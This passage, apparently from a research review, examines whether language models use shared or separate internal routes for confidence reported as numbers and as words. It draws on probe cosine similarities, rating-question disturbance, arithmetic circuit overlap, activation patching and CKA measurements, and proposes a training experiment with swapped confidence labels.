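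Together, these results suggest that an abstention and a confidence report can rely on different states. This may be due more to timing than to format, because a model that abstains instead of answering has no answer to assess. The same would be true with an abstain token that replaces the answer, but a token that follows the answer could draw on the state at the line break.

#### Nearly orthogonal directions

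*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compares the direction in hidden-state space that predicts accuracy with the direction that predicts stated confidence. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, linear probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new data, but the cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The paper concludes that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but mostly fails to express it.

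The low cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fitted one probe to prompts that asked only for an answer and the other to prompts that asked only for confidence, so the probes differed in their prompts as well as their targets. Two random directions are also nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. And orthogonal probes can still give correlated outputs. For example, if a hidden state has two numbers that usually rise and fall together, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but strongly correlated outputs.

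The relationship also changed with the prompt. In another analysis, the researchers computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average state for low-confidence examples from the average for high-confidence ones, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response.

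These results distinguish stated confidence from accuracy, but not one report format from another. To show that the formats use separate routes, researchers would have to find different directions for confidence stated in numbers and confidence stated in words. In the closest comparison, Kumaran measured the overlap between the directions for verbal and token-based confidence after the answer. The cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3, so even closely related models differ.

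#### How a rating question disturbs the state

Asking a model for a report can change the state it reports from. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9 at different points in a conversation.

One experiment measured each probe's score at the start of the model's reply, once after a rating question and once after the user's real next message. The rating question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question unrelated to feelings, about the length of the previous response, shifted it just as much.

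The ratings mostly followed the disturbed state. In the combinations of model and state where ratings and probe scores were clearly related, the score before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the score after the question explained 13.6%. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later score may partly reflect the rating the model is about to write.

If confidence works similarly, asking for a number and asking for a word could put the model into different states. The two reports could then disagree as if they came from separate routes, even if the model had stored a single estimate. But a question can't change the hidden states of earlier tokens, only the state from which the model writes its reply. Gemma retrieved its confidence from the line break before the request. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence of such retrieval for the four states they studied,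 and they tested only one rating format, so the analogy with confidence may not hold.

#### Shared circuits in arithmetic

A more developed test for separate routes comes from arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

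A format's circuit is the 1% of units that contributed most to the model's answers in that format, as estimated by a fast approximation of activation patching. The average overlap between the digit and English circuits, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit, was 0.145. This means the two circuits shared about a quarter of their units, compared with about 1% for two random sets of the same size. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian, 0.47, could be due to chance.

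The overlap predicted failure better than success. When a problem written in words barely engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong, but engaging that circuit didn't guarantee a right answer.

This approach could be extended by measuring the overlap between a model's circuits for numeric and verbal confidence, and testing whether it predicts how well training transfers. But the arithmetic study varied the format of the question, not of a report. An arithmetic problem also has the same right answer in every format, while there is no single correct way to turn a probability into a word. de Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the method works, and that using the same units doesn't prove that a model performs the same computation. Confidence circuits seem at least stable enough to compare, since *Wired for Overconfidence* finds that the components behind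 inflated confidence are largely the same across datasets.

#### A test that swaps states between formats

Activation patching could also test whether the two formats use separate routes. A researcher would ask the model to rate its confidence as a number for a high-confidence answer and as a word for a low-confidence answer, then copy the hidden state at the final colon from the first prompt into the second. If the model writes "high", the formats share a code at that point. If its word doesn't change, or it writes a digit, the code is specific to the format.

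*Beyond Language* (2026) uses this design to compare English prose, mathematical notation and computer code in five models. When the researchers copied a state from English into mathematical notation, 65% to 73% of the ten likeliest next tokens stayed the same, compared with only 16% to 22% when they copied it into code. The overlap was highest when they replaced the state in an early layer, which weakens the evidence because later layers can then rebuild the original state from the rest of the text. An experiment on confidence would also need to count how often the copied state moves the reported confidence toward that of the other answer.

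### Pretrained meaning

#### Numbers and markers after training

If pretraining has already taught a model what a format means, learning to report in that format should require fewer internal changes. The best evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who compared hidden states before and after training a model to write a numeric confidence, and did the same for a model trained to write the "uncertain" marker.

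They measured the change with centered kernel alignment, or CKA. In its usual linear form, the calculation for one layer goes as follows:

1. Run the same responses through the original and the trained model, and save one hidden state for each response.
2. For each model, subtract the average state from every state. Then take the dot product of each pair of states, which gives a table of how similar the responses look to that model.
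3. Compare the two tables, K for the original model and L for the trained one:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

A CKA of 1 means that the responses kept their relative arrangement, even if training rotated or rescaled the whole space. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and three responses have the states 1, 2 and 3. If training changes these to 10, 20 and 30, CKA is still 1. If it changes them to 1, 3 and 2, CKA drops to 0.25.

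CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer with numeric confidence, but fell progressively in the late layers with the marker. The weights changed by similar amounts in both cases, so heavier training alone doesn't explain the difference. The embeddings of the marker's tokens also moved more than those of random tokens.

Guo and colleagues conclude that numeric training sharpens an existing confidence signal, while marker training builds a new internal state. Their analysis of the late layers supports the claim about numeric training, because many wrong answers that led to high numbers in those layers before training led to low numbers afterward.

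The comparison can't show that the format caused the difference, because timing and reward differed too. The model always wrote the number after its answer, but it had to learn when to write the marker. Training the model to write a number in the middle of its reasoning might have changed the late layers just as much.

CKA can also stay high when something important changes. It depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most, so a small shift along one direction can change the reported number while barely affecting CKA. The result for numbers is equally consistent with a shared signal and with pretrained meaning, because training has little to build under either explanation.

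#### Evidence from tokens without a history

Starting a classifier from the model's own output rows instead of random ones closed most of its gap with ConfTuner, which suggests that pretrained meaning helps a format carry over to new questions. But such meaning doesn't seem to be essential. Chuang and colleagues' confidence tokens had none, yet their scores still helped on a dataset absent from training, and Lin and colleagues' GPT-3 learned arbitrary names as easily as ordered words.

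These experiments don't test the main prediction, which is about transfer from one format to another. ConfTuner's word test doesn't settle it either, because the prompt defined the words, so Llama didn't have to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

#### A test with reversed words

A clean test would train four versions of one model on the same graded answers, each with a different set of three labels, and then ask all of them for a number. The explanations predict different changes in the AUROC of those numbers:

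| Labels used in training | Shared signal | Separate routes | Pretrained meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low", "medium" and "high" | Rises | No change | Rises |
| The same words with "low" and "high" swapped | Rises | No change | Falls |
| Three new tokens with random embeddings | Rises | No change | No change |
| Three new tokens that start with the embeddings of the three words | Rises | No change | Rises |

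The version with swapped words is the most informative. If a model has learned to write "high" after its wrong answers and still associates "high" with large numbers, it should start giving its wrong answers higher numbers than its right ones. For a fair comparison, all four versions would first have to reach a similar AUROC with their own labels, and the prompt that asks for a number couldn't mention those labels.
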